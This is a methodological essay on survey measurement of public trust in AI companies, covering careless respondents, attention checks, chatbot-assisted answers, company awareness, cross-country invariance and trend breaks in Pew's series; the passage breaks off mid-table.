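Careless answers can change a trust figure even if nobody is lying. Suppose that 15% of people truly trust AI companies, and that a question has four possible answers, two of which count as trust. Someone who picks at random has a 50% chance of counting as trusting. If 10% of respondents do this, the result is:

(90% × 15%) + (10% × 50%) = 13.5% + 5% = 18.5%

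If 20% of respondents pick at random, it is:

(80% × 15%) + (20% × 50%) = 12% + 10% = 22%

A pollster who ran both surveys would report a rise of 3.5 points, even though nobody's trust had changed. Interviewing more people would not reduce this bias, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

The general formula is:

result = (1 − c) × t + c × g

Suppose c is the share of respondents who are careless, t is the share of attentive respondents who trust AI companies, and g is the chance that a careless answer counts as trust. Carelessness then changes the result by c × (g − t), which moves it towards g. For example, if 10% of respondents were careless and g were 50%, a true figure of 70% would be measured as 68%. The error is largest for opinions that are very rare or very common, which is one reason why the poll on the Holocaust was so inaccurate and polls on presidential approval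 are often more accurate.

If careless respondents choose at random, adding "don't know" as a fifth option reduces g to 40% and the first result from 18.5% to 17.5%. But they may not choose at random. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), a study of more than 60,000 interviews, found that bogus respondents tended to choose positive answers. If 80% of careless respondents chose an answer that counts as trust, the first result would rise from 18.5% to 21.5%.

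Random answers can also create a false gap between age groups. If 20% of supposedly young respondents and 5% of older ones pick at random, and 15% of both groups truly trust AI companies, the survey shows 22% trust among the young and about 17% among the old.

A pollster could in principle reverse the formula to recover the true figure, but the answer depends heavily on the share of careless respondents. A result of 18.5% implies true trust of 16.8% if 5% of respondents were careless, but 11.6% if 18% were. Both shares are realistic for opt-in samples. Pew Research Center put bogus respondents at 4% to 7% in 2020, depending on the source, and a different test on a 2024 sample, described below, flagged 18%.

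### Checks for inattention

Some checks ask questions that have only one sensible answer, and others use the survey's own records of how people responded. Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys*, call these direct and indirect measures. The common checks all have weaknesses:

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | Tells people to choose a particular answer | A single item misclassifies many people |
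| Trap question | Asks about something almost nobody has done | People paying just enough attention can pass |
| Response time | Flags people who finish very quickly | It misses most bogus respondents |
| Straight-lining | Flags people who keep giving the same answer | Some people really hold the same view throughout |
| Repeated question | Asks for the same fact twice, such as age and year of birth | A consistent liar passes |

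*Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues, 2019) tested eight direct checks of attention on 2,526 Americans. Four were questions on their own page that told people to give an answer they would not normally choose, and 25% to 58% of respondents passed each one. The other four were rows in a list of opinions, such as "two is greater than one", and 61% to 90% passed each one. The harder checks separated very attentive people from moderately attentive ones, while the easier checks identified people who were hardly reading. Using two checks of each kind worked nearly as well as using all eight.

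The researchers then tested whether their attention scores predicted careful answers to other questions. They used three questions about economic policy, two with the liberal answer at the low end of the scale and one with it at the high end. Among attentive people, answers to the two matching questions should correlate positively, and answers to a matching and a reversed question should correlate negatively, with a difference of about 1 between the two correlations. The difference was 0.92 among the most attentive fifth of the sample and 0.03 among the least attentive fifth, who evidently did not notice that one scale was reversed.

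A survey about AI companies could include one reversed item to check how carefully people answer. Researchers should leave it out of the trust score because negative wording can create a separate factor.

Speeding and straight-lining (giving the same answer repeatedly) are the easiest problems to check for, because survey software already records the data needed. The OECD's 2021 Trust Survey excluded people who answered very quickly or gave the same response to most questions (Nguyen, Frey and colleagues, 2022, *Survey design and technical documentation supporting the 2021 OECD Survey*). Excluding people for repeated answers is risky in a survey about trust, because someone who completely distrusts every institution on a list would honestly answer 0 each time, and removing such people would raise the average.

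In an experiment, attention checks should come before the part that differs between groups. Suppose half the sample reads about a data leak at an AI company, the other half reads nothing, and both then take a check. If the story bores people who care little about privacy, more of them will fail the check in the half that read it. Removing everyone who fails then leaves that half unusually worried about privacy, and its low trust may have little to do with the story. An earlier check avoids this problem because both halves have had the same experience up to that point.

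### What happens when researchers remove people

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of cleaning up an opt-in survey. He and his team at Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults in November 2024, just after the presidential election. They asked four trap questions: whether people used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform (6% said yes), had received money in 2023 from an agency that closed in 1920 (9%), had visited the International Space Station (10%), or had served on a rare type of icebreaker (8%). In total, 18% said yes to at least one.

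The second method was an automated service that tests people before a survey begins. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a national voter file.

| | No removal | Trap questions | Automated service | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of appearing first in a list of answers | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
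| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Trap questions did about as well as the automated service on most measures while removing far fewer people. Using the voter file made the data worse because it removed the people who declined to give a name and address, about half the sample, and they had answered more carefully than the rest. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. The method is especially unsuitable for surveys about AI companies because people who withhold their address may also distrust companies with personal data, and removing them would then inflate measured trust.

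Cleaning the data made the voting estimate less accurate. Trump won by about 2 points, so the original tie was closer to the truth than any of the corrected figures. The genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, while the bogus ones leaned heavily towards Trump, and these two errors had nearly cancelled out. Mercer thinks many bogus respondents name the winner, because in an earlier study they mostly claimed to have voted for Biden. In a poll about AI companies, the errors could instead add up, because careless answers and too many AI users might both raise the figure for trust.

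Removing suspect respondents can also introduce a new bias. *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), from NORC, a research organisation that runs its own probability panel, warns that strict screening may exclude people with weak digital skills or poor internet connections. These people may use AI less and trust its makers less. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 100 pick one of two answers at random, and 15% of the other 900 trust AI companies. A check removes all 100 careless people but also 100 genuine respondents, only 5 of whom trust AI companies. The survey then shows 130 trusting people out of 800, or 16%, which is much closer to the true 15% than the 18.5% it would show without the check, but still too high.

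Researchers can limit the damage by setting their rules for removing people before they see the data and publishing results with and without those people. Berinsky and colleagues' 2019 study supports reporting results by level of attention. In an experiment that described the same choice in two ways, the wording had little effect on the least attentive fifth of respondents and a clear effect on everyone else. Keeping only people who passed a difficult attention check would have discarded many moderately attentive people who responded to the wording in much the same way as the most attentive.

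### Answers written by AI

Some respondents ask a chatbot to help with their answers, and some accounts may belong to software that completes surveys by itself. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often confuse the two. Unlike a program, a person who uses a chatbot to tidy up an answer may still be reporting their own opinion.

Participants on some survey platforms commonly use AI to help write their answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from a popular research platform said they had done so. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied 250 people in the summer of 2025 and estimated that the share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and their estimates include people who only used AI to polish their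 own wording.

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* also found that AI-written answers were more uniform and more positive than human ones. In a survey about AI companies, a respondent might use OpenAI's chatbot to answer a question about OpenAI. However, much of this evidence concerns written answers, while most trust questions ask people to choose an option.

Fully automated answers appear to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Detection tests flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on the other platforms. The flagged answers seemed to come from old-fashioned scripts more than from modern AI. Differences between platforms in how carefully humans answered had a several times larger effect on data quality.

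Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded this study, employs its lead author and has not let outside researchers examine the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could pass as a survey respondent, objected on these grounds. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Prolific, reply that Westwood showed what AI can do in a single survey but did not show that it has spread through managed panels. Both points are fair, and the true rate remains uncertain.

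The rate could also change quickly. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that careful, coherent answers are no longer proof of good data. Attention checks therefore offer less protection than they used to, and it matters more how a panel verifies its members' identities.

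### Whether people know the companies

People can read every question carefully and still know little about the subject. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies on a list they had heard of:

| Company | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Google | 96% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Anthropic | 47% |
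| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company | 42% |
| xAI, founded by Elon Musk | 15% |
| Moros, an invented company | 1.8% |

AI products are better known than many of the firms behind them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 87% of adults had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 72% in 2024. People can also recognise a company without having an opinion of it. Nearly half of voters recognised Anthropic's name, but only about a quarter of adults in Morning Consult's polling from about the same time had an opinion of the company.

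Reassuringly, few people claimed to know Moros, a company that does not exist. This figure is not directly comparable with the 6% in Pew's survey who claimed to use Fizzypress. Alvarez and colleagues let people tick the names they knew, so someone who hurried past the list without ticking anything passed the test. Pew required a yes or no for each platform, which exposes people who say yes to everything.

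Neither survey asked for an opinion of the invented company. A better test here would include a firm like Moros in a list of companies and ask how much people trust each one. Attentive people who rated it would have to rely on something other than knowledge of the firm, such as their general view of technology or business. If many people rated it, ratings of little-known real companies would be suspect too.

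Polls about AI executives suggest how common such answers can be. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) describes an April survey of 2,000 adults that offered "not familiar with this person" as an answer. Half of respondents chose it for Amodei, 24% were neutral, and 13% had an unfavourable view. In the CNBC and Generation Lab poll, which apparently had no such option, more than three in four young adults did not trust him.

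In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), 31% of adults were unfamiliar with Altman, even though he is much better known than Dario Amodei. Altman had the higher favourable rating overall (18% to 12%), but Amodei had the higher one among people who gave a favourable or unfavourable rating (48% to 39%). Morning Consult's ratings of their companies show the same pattern.

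Verasight's "not familiar" option is a simple knowledge filter, which separates people who know the subject from those who do not. With a stricter filter, pollsters first ask whether people have heard of a company, then ask only those who have whether they trust it. This prevents many invented opinions but can leave few people to answer. In a random sample of 1,000 voters, only about 150 would have heard of xAI, and the margin of error for their answers would be about 8 points either way.

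The people who pass a filter may also differ from those who don't. Awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less, and about 12 points higher among men than among women. A filtered result for Anthropic would therefore overrepresent Democrats, men and highly educated people. Pollsters should publish the result together with the share of respondents who passed the filter.

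A filter based on a company's name can exclude people with relevant experience, such as someone who uses ChatGPT every day but does not know that OpenAI makes it. Pollsters could instead ask about "OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT", although answers would then depend more on what people think of the product. They can measure this effect by showing the longer description to a random half of the sample and asking everyone the trust question, with "not familiar" as an option.

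## Comparing trust between countries

Two countries with equal trust in AI companies can have different average survey scores, even if every respondent reads carefully and knows the companies. People in one country may use the scale differently, understand the question differently or feel less free to criticise. In autumn 2024, Cvetkovic and colleagues asked people in twelve countries how much they trusted "tech companies developing AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.59 in Brazil and 2.97 in Ireland. This suggests that Brazilians trust these companies far more than the Irish do, but part of the gap may come from differences in how people answer.

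### How equal trust can produce unequal answers

To compare countries, researchers add one more part, the intercept, to the formula used in factor analysis:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

Trust is the latent variable, measured from the same reference point in every country. The intercept is the average answer of people whose trust is at that point. The loading is how many points answers rise when trust rises by one unit. Error is random, so it largely averages out over many respondents.

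Suppose people in two countries have equal trust, one unit above the reference point, and answer an item that runs from 0 to 10. The loading is 1.5 in both countries, but the intercepts differ:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Loading × trust | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Average answer | 5.5 | 6.3 |

Trust appears 0.8 points higher in country B. If the answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, about 50% of people in country A and 63% in country B answer 6 or higher. A pollster would then report a gap of 13 percentage points that does not exist. Interviewing more people would not remove this gap. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the margin of error for the difference in average scores is only about 0.2 points, so the false difference would easily be statistically significant.

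An intercept may be high because a translator chose a milder word for "trust", because people tend to give high ratings, or because they hold back criticism. Unequal intercepts can also hide a real difference. If trust in country B were about half a unit lower than in country A, the two averages would be almost identical.

Loadings can differ too. Suppose daily users of AI have one unit more trust than non-users in both countries, but the loading is 1.5 in country A and 0.75 in country B. The survey would show a gap of 1.5 points in country A and 0.75 in country B. A researcher might wrongly conclude that using AI is linked twice as strongly to trust in country A.

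### The three levels of measurement invariance

Researchers test for these problems by fitting the same factor model in every country and then requiring more and more of its numbers to be equal:

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the structure of people's opinions |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly trust is related to other things, such as using AI |
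| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of trust |

If requiring equal numbers makes the model fit much worse, that level of invariance fails. The traditional chi-square test of fit is too strict for this purpose, because it rejects trivial differences when samples are large. As Bratt (2025) explains in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, many researchers instead use limits that Chen proposed in 2007. Adding a set of constraints should not lower CFI by more than 0.01 or raise RMSEA by more than 0.015. (CFI and RMSEA are the fit statistics introduced in the section on competence and motives.)

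For questions with few answer options, thresholds replace intercepts. A threshold is the level of trust at which a person moves from one answer to the next, such as from "not very much" to "quite a lot" of confidence.

Nobody can test a single item for invariance. An average of 5.5 could come from an intercept of 4.0 plus 1.5 points of trust, or from an intercept of 4.8 plus 0.7 points, and the average alone does not show which. With several items, the test can detect one that is out of line with the others:

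| Average rating of AI companies | Country A | Country B, one biased item | Country B, three biased items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Concern for the public | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Competence | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

The test detects the bias when it affects only the honesty item, but not when it affects all three items equally. In the second case, the model counts the whole 0.8 points as extra trust. A general habit of giving high marks would have this effect, so passing the test does not prove that two countries are comparable.

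### What the tests found for political institutions

No validated scale of trust in AI companies exists, so the most relevant tests cover trust in political institutions. *Evaluating Measurement Invariance for Social and Political Trust in Western Europe* (Coromina and Davidov, 2013) used the European Social Survey (ESS). *Testing the Measurement Invariance of Political Trust across the Globe* (Breustedt, 2018) used the World Values Survey (WVS) and summarised earlier tests, including one by Schneider on a mix of democracies and autocracies. *Putting 'political' back in political trust* (van der Meer and Ouattara, 2019) applied a stricter model to seven international surveys.

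| Study | Countries | Institutions rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coromina and Davidov | 7 in Western Europe, 2002 to 2008 | Parliament, legal system, politicians | Partial metric invariance in all 7, partial scalar invariance in 3 |
| Schneider | 35 in Europe and the former Soviet Union, 2010 | Several sets, including government, parliament and parties | Partial metric invariance in 35, partial scalar invariance in up to 29 |
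| Breustedt | 32 democracies, 2010 to 2014 | Police, courts, government, parties, parliament, civil service | Same structure in 19, full invariance in 3 |
| van der Meer and Ouattara | 119, in 161 national surveys | Varied by survey | The model fitted 1 survey |

"Partial" invariance means that some loadings or intercepts differ between countries while others are the same.

Breustedt's results show that trust can have the same structure across countries and still not be comparable. The best model separated trust in representative institutions, such as parliament, from trust in the police and courts. Breustedt dropped the civil service because it did not fit clearly into either group, then removed 13 countries where the model had problems, including the United States, the Netherlands and Mexico. The remaining 19 shared the same structure. But requiring equal loadings and thresholds lowered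 CFI from 0.999 to 0.980 and raised RMSEA from 0.048 to 0.123, far beyond Chen's limits.

Breustedt looked separately at six post-communist countries and found full invariance only across Poland, Romania and Slovenia. Breustedt made many of the choices in this analysis after seeing the data, so a new survey would have to confirm that even these three countries are comparable.

Schneider's measures became more comparable across countries without the former Soviet autocracies. A possible reason, according to Breustedt, is that citizens find it hard to tell institutions apart when none can check another, so trust in one develops together with trust in the rest. A question about the courts may therefore measure trust in the regime in one country and trust in judges in another.

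#### The Rasch test

Van der Meer and Ouattara used the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and treats institutions like exam questions of varying difficulty. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no answers, it is:

probability of trusting an institution = e^(B − D) ÷ (1 + e^(B − D))

B is how trusting the person is, D is how hard the institution is to trust, and e is about 2.718. A person with a B of 1 has a 73% chance of trusting an institution with a D of 0, a 50% chance if D is 1, and a 27% chance if D is 2. The model requires every institution to separate trusting people from distrustful ones equally sharply, and the order of difficulty to be the same for everyone.

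Only the Arab Barometer survey of Tunisia fitted. The Afrobarometer survey of Tunisia did not, so even the Arab Barometer result may not be reliable.

This result is less damaging to comparisons between countries than it seems, because the Rasch model requires all the items in a country to have equal loadings. Scalar invariance allows the loading for parliament to differ from the loading for the police, as long as each is the same in every country. A less strict model, which assumes only that more trusting people are more likely to trust each institution, fitted the data in nearly every survey.

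Van der Meer and Ouattara also found that the order in which people trust institutions varies between countries, which matters more for country rankings. The government is among the most trusted institutions in Argentina and Chile but among the least trusted in many European countries. These differences could be real, since some governments may deserve more trust than others. Either way, a country's rank can depend on which institution the survey names.

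The authors therefore recommend checking whether conclusions hold for several institutions. Researchers studying trust in AI companies could do the same by ranking countries separately on trust in Google, OpenAI and a Chinese firm such as DeepSeek. If one country leads on all three, its lead does not depend on the choice of company.

### Remedies and what they assume

Researchers have several ways to compare countries when full invariance fails or when they suspect that people use a scale differently. Each replaces the assumption of full comparability with a weaker one:

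| Remedy | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial invariance | Lets some items differ and compares trust using the rest | The remaining items, usually at least two, are comparable |
| Alignment | Looks for country averages that leave most items nearly equal and a few very different | Only a minority of items are biased |
| Anchoring vignettes | Adjusts for how people rate the same fictional cases | People judge the cases and themselves by the same standard, and understand the cases alike everywhere |
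| Translation checks | A second translator puts the question back into the original language | Questions that mean the same draw the same answers |
| Response-style correction | Subtracts each person's average rating of other things | Countries do not really differ in that average |

Partial invariance relies on a judgment about which items are biased, and the data cannot fully confirm that judgment. If two items give one result and a third gives another, researchers normally treat the third as biased, although the first two could share a bias and the third could be unbiased.

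Alignment automates the search for comparable items. It starts with a separate model for each country and penalizes each remaining difference by roughly its square root. Three differences of 0.3 therefore add a penalty of about 1.64, while one difference of 0.9 adds about 0.95. The method favors the single large difference because it assumes that one odd item is more likely than many slightly odd ones. Its inventors, Asparouhov and Muthén, first suggested that comparisons are usually valid when up to 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ. Bratt notes that they later accepted higher shares.

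An anchoring vignette is a short description of a fictional person or situation. A survey about AI companies could use this one: "Ana gives a company's chatbot her medical records without asking what the company will do with them. How much does Ana trust the company?" If people in country A rate Ana's trust at 6.0 on average and people in country B rate it at 6.8, people in country B appear to rate 0.8 points more generously. Subtracting this difference would remove the false gap in the earlier example.

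The adjustment fails if Ana's situation means different things in different countries. Where strict privacy laws protect medical records, for example, she can give hers to the company without trusting it as much. Vignettes also don't correct for fear, because people who are afraid to share their own opinions can still describe a fictional Ana honestly.

Even a careful translation can change the answers. Breustedt points out that people may not see the same distance between "a great deal" and "quite a lot" of trust in every language. Researchers can test a translation by randomly giving bilingual people one of the two versions, although people who speak only one of the languages may respond differently from bilingual people.

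Correcting for response style removes real differences along with false ones. Someone who rates AI companies at 7 and other institutions at 6 on average gets a corrected score of +1, as does someone who rates AI companies at 4 and the others at 3. The first person may tend to give higher ratings, or may trust institutions more. The corrected score measures only trust in AI companies relative to other institutions.

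### Whether simple averages are good enough

Bratt argues that researchers can often skip these corrections when they only want to describe how countries differ. The evidence is ESS responses from 546,954 people in 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. The survey measured political trust and trust in other people with three items each. Scalar invariance failed for both measures. Using alignment, Bratt found that 20% to 41% of the loadings and intercepts for political trust differed between countries, depending on the year.

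Even so, simple country averages of political trust correlated with the corrected scores at 0.983 to 0.998. A single item, trust in politicians, correlated with the corrected scores at about 0.96 or higher. Averages are also easier to understand, and researchers can compare them across datasets, which they cannot do with factor scores.

High correlations leave more room for error than they seem to. If the correlation is 0.98, the part of the average that the corrected score does not explain has a standard deviation about 20% as large as that of the averages themselves:

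√(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.20

If country averages on a 0-to-10 scale had a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical error would be about 0.2 points for one country and about 0.3 points for the difference between two countries. For a single item with a correlation of 0.96, the error for one country would be nearly 0.3 points. Simple averages can therefore separate a very trusting country from a very distrustful one but may put similar countries in the wrong order.

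This may explain why Coromina and Davidov were less favourable to simple scores. They compared rankings based on sums of answers with rankings based on latent scores and warned that sums can be inaccurate. They studied only seven Western European countries, which probably had more similar levels of trust than Bratt's 39, so a small error could more easily change the order.

Bratt also found that simple averages look too precise. In comparisons of political trust between countries, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 2.1% to 5.8% of cases with simple averages and in 3.5% to 10.1% with corrected scores. A ranking based on simple averages would therefore make some differences look clearer than they are.

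The bigger problem is that both kinds of score come from the same answers, so they can agree and both be wrong. For example, in Bratt's data, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the ESS let people fill in the questionnaire themselves during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the others kept their interviewers. Measured trust dropped in the nine countries and recovered when the interviewers returned. Bratt thinks people gave less flattering answers when no interviewer was present.

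The invariance test did not detect this change. It made the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds look most comparable in the affected round, when they were least comparable. The share of loadings and intercepts that differed was 27.1% in the round before, 18.3% in the affected round and 23.0% in the round after.

Bratt's argument therefore holds for large differences in a well-run survey. The ESS uses strict probability samples, and in most rounds it interviews everyone in the same way. International polls about AI often lack these advantages, and correcting the scores would not fix that.

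### Three international surveys about AI

Three surveys support most claims about which countries trust AI more. Cvetkovic and colleagues, led from Tampere University in Finland, asked directly about companies. The polling firm Ipsos runs a yearly survey on AI, which covered 32 countries in 2026. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 47 countries, with a focus on work. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the Melbourne survey and the 2025 Ipsos survey. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* discusses the 2026 survey.

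| | Tampere | Ipsos | Melbourne and KPMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "How much do you trust" AI in general, AI companies and social media giants | Statements to agree with, including one on companies that use AI protecting personal data | Whether people rely on AI's output and feel comfortable sharing information with it |
| Sample | 11,259 users of AI and smart devices in 12 countries | 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025, and 32 countries in 2026 | 48,340 people in 47 countries, surveyed online |
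| Ranking | Brazil and South Africa highest, Ireland lowest | Southeast Asia among the most optimistic, English-speaking countries more nervous | India, China and Nigeria high, North America and Europe lower |
| Invariance | Not tested for the trust items | No test reported in either account | No test reported by Stanford HAI |

#### The Tampere study

The Tampere researchers used two survey firms. Norstat recruited respondents in six countries and Dynata in the other six. Every Dynata country has a higher average than every Norstat country:

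| Country | Survey firm | Average age | Trust in AI companies (1 to 7) | Points above trust in social media giants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Dynata | 40 | 4.59 | 0.56 |
| South Africa | Dynata | 37 | 4.37 | 0.61 |
| Japan | Dynata | 47 | 3.93 | 0.48 |
| Portugal | Dynata | 45 | 3.84 | 0.52 |
| Australia | Dynata | 44 | 3.64 | 0.54 |
| United States | Dynata | 44 | 3.44 | 0.42 |
| Finland | Norstat | 49 | 3.21 | 0.35 |
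| Italy | Norstat | 51 | 3.16 | 0.43 |
| Poland | Norstat | 51 | 3.16 | 0.30 |
| France | Norstat | 51 | 3.15 | 0.41 |
| Germany | Norstat | 52 | 3.06 | 0.60 |
| Ireland | Norstat | 52 | 2.97 | 0.52 |

The same split appears in the ratings of AI in general and of social media giants. It could reflect a real difference between European and other countries, since all six Norstat countries are European. But Portugal, the only European country in the Dynata group, scores 0.63 points higher than Finland, the highest-scoring Norstat country. The Dynata samples were also younger, and the two firms may attract different kinds of people. Surveying the same country through both firms would show how much of the gap comes from recruitment.

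The choice of respondents adds to the uncertainty. The study included only people who used at least one of several technologies every day, including chatbots, smart watches and robot vacuum cleaners. In countries where few people own such devices, those who do may be unusually enthusiastic about technology.

The last column shows each country's rating of AI companies minus its rating of social media giants, a simple correction for response style. The correction shrinks the range of country averages from 1.62 points to 0.31 and moves Germany from second-lowest to second-highest. The countries therefore differ mainly in something that affects both ratings, which could be general trust in technology companies, a tendency to give high ratings or the kind of people recruited. The correction also removes some real trust, partly because the questionnaire gave Google as an example in both categories.

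Translation cannot explain all the differences. Ireland, the United States, Australia and South Africa all used the English questionnaire, and their averages ranged from 2.97 to 4.37. For the other languages, the researchers used professional translators and had their work translated back into English.

These problems matter less for the study's main purpose, which was to find out what predicts trust within each country. Raising every Brazilian's answer by the same amount would change Brazil's rank but not the relationship between trust and, say, confidence in using AI. The ranking itself is weak evidence. Chance alone could explain the gap between any two of Finland, Italy, Poland, France and Germany.

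#### The Ipsos survey

In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 48% of respondents across the 30 countries agreed with the statement that they trust companies that use AI to keep their personal data safe. The statement covers any company that uses AI, so it is a weak measure of trust in firms such as OpenAI. The survey's better-known results concern excitement and nervousness about AI products.

If people in some countries are more inclined to agree with any statement, those countries will look more enthusiastic about AI than they are. They should also look more nervous, because Ipsos also measures nervousness by asking people whether they agree with a statement. In China and Indonesia, where excitement was highest, fewer than half of respondents said AI products made them nervous. A habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to explain their enthusiasm.

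In 2026, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Ipsos found that Americans, Canadians, Australians and the British were more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most countries. These are opinions about AI's effects, and a country could rank differently on trust in AI companies.

#### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

The Melbourne questions are closer to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, because they cover relying on AI and giving it information. But they are about AI tools at work rather than the companies that make them. Stanford HAI reports that 53% of employees trusted AI for work. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries, and much higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

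Online samples make this ranking hard to interpret. In Nigeria, respondents were more urban and better educated than the population. In the study, differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education, so those two traits are unlikely to explain them. Differences in how much respondents use and like technology still could.

### What "AI companies" brings to mind in other countries

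The Tampere questionnaire gave OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and IBM as examples of AI companies. All four are American, so only American respondents were answering about companies from their own country.

People's opinions of the United States could affect their answers. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. Liu and colleagues' experiment with a supposedly Chinese AI model showed that a company's nationality can matter too.

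Whether this is a bias depends on what the researchers want to measure. A French respondent who distrusts OpenAI because it is subject to American law has a real reason to do so. The answer misleads only if the researchers present it as distrust of AI companies in general, since the same person may trust Mistral, a French AI company.

Leaving out the examples would not solve the problem, because people would think of their own. In China, many would probably think of Chinese firms, so a comparison with France could be comparing trust in domestic companies with trust in foreign ones. A better survey would ask about the same few international companies everywhere and add a leading domestic company where one exists. It could also show the examples to a random half of respondents and ask the other half which companies they had in mind.

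### When people are afraid to criticise

High trust ratings can reflect fear. Van der Meer and Ouattara found that the president was the most trusted institution in some highly repressive African states, including Burundi, Sudan and Zimbabwe. Some people there may sincerely admire the president, but others may worry about who will see their answers.

Criticising a company is usually safer than criticising a president, but the risk grows where the state owns an AI company, relies on it for surveillance or promotes AI as a national project. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all rank high in the Melbourne survey, and their governments strongly support AI. Fear is unlikely to fully explain these rankings, because India and Nigeria, where people can criticise companies more freely, also rank high.

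Researchers can reduce the pressure by letting people answer in private and not recording their names. They should use the same method in every country, since the ESS results suggest that an interviewer's presence can raise measured trust even in democracies.

A list experiment protects respondents better because nobody has to reveal an opinion on the sensitive subject. A random half of respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same three plus "I distrust the company that makes this country's leading chatbot". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.8, about 30% of people distrust the company. If only 10% say so when asked directly, many people are probably hiding their distrust.

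The method assumes that the extra statement does not change how people count the other three, and that they count honestly. It also needs a large sample. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

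## Comparing trust between years

Comparing a country with itself over time avoids the problems of translation and of national habits in using a scale. But measurement invariance can fail between years too. At least five changes can move a trend line while everyone's opinion stays the same:

| What changes | How it can move the result |
|---|---|
| The wording | A milder or harsher question draws different answers |
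| The survey mode, such as web or telephone | People may give more flattering answers to an interviewer |
| The sample supplier | The new supplier's panel may contain more users of AI |
| The meaning of "AI" | Respondents judge a different technology under the same name |
| The people who answer | People with other opinions join or leave |

Switching to a new panel supplier can have a large effect on measured trust. ChatGPT users made up 26% of the first EMI panel described in the section on samples and 55% of the second. If 30% of ChatGPT users and 10% of everyone else trusted AI companies, a pollster who switched from the first panel to the second would see trust rise from 15% to 21%, even if nobody changed their mind. The pollster could avoid this error by using both suppliers in the year of the switch and measuring the gap between their results.

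### The break in Pew's series

As an earlier section mentioned, Pew changed the wording of its question about concern over AI after 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) nevertheless describes concern as "up from 37% in 2021". The full results, from Pew Research Center (2026), show when the increase happened:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
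|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (old wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The new wording is not the main reason for the increase. Concern hardly changed when the wording did, then rose by 14 points in eight months while the wording stayed the same. Starting the trend in 2022 instead of 2021 would lead to almost the same conclusion.

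The new wording could still have had an effect. If it lowered measured concern by 5 points, concern actually rose by 6 points between 2021 and 2022, not 1. Pew could have measured the effect by giving each wording to a random half of the 2022 sample. With 2,500 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3 points.

The change was also smaller than it looks. The old question began by defining AI programs as software that learns human tasks, such as recognising speech. The new question has no definition, but Pew Research Center (2023) put almost the same definition in the previous question, which asked how much people had heard about AI.

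Pew's respondents also all answered online until June 2024, and since then a few have answered by telephone. This can't have moved the results much. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 189 of 5,119 respondents used the telephone. Even if the share who were concerned was 20 points lower among them than among online respondents, they would lower the overall share by only about 0.7 points before weighting.

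The flat line since 2023 hides large changes that nearly cancel out:

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
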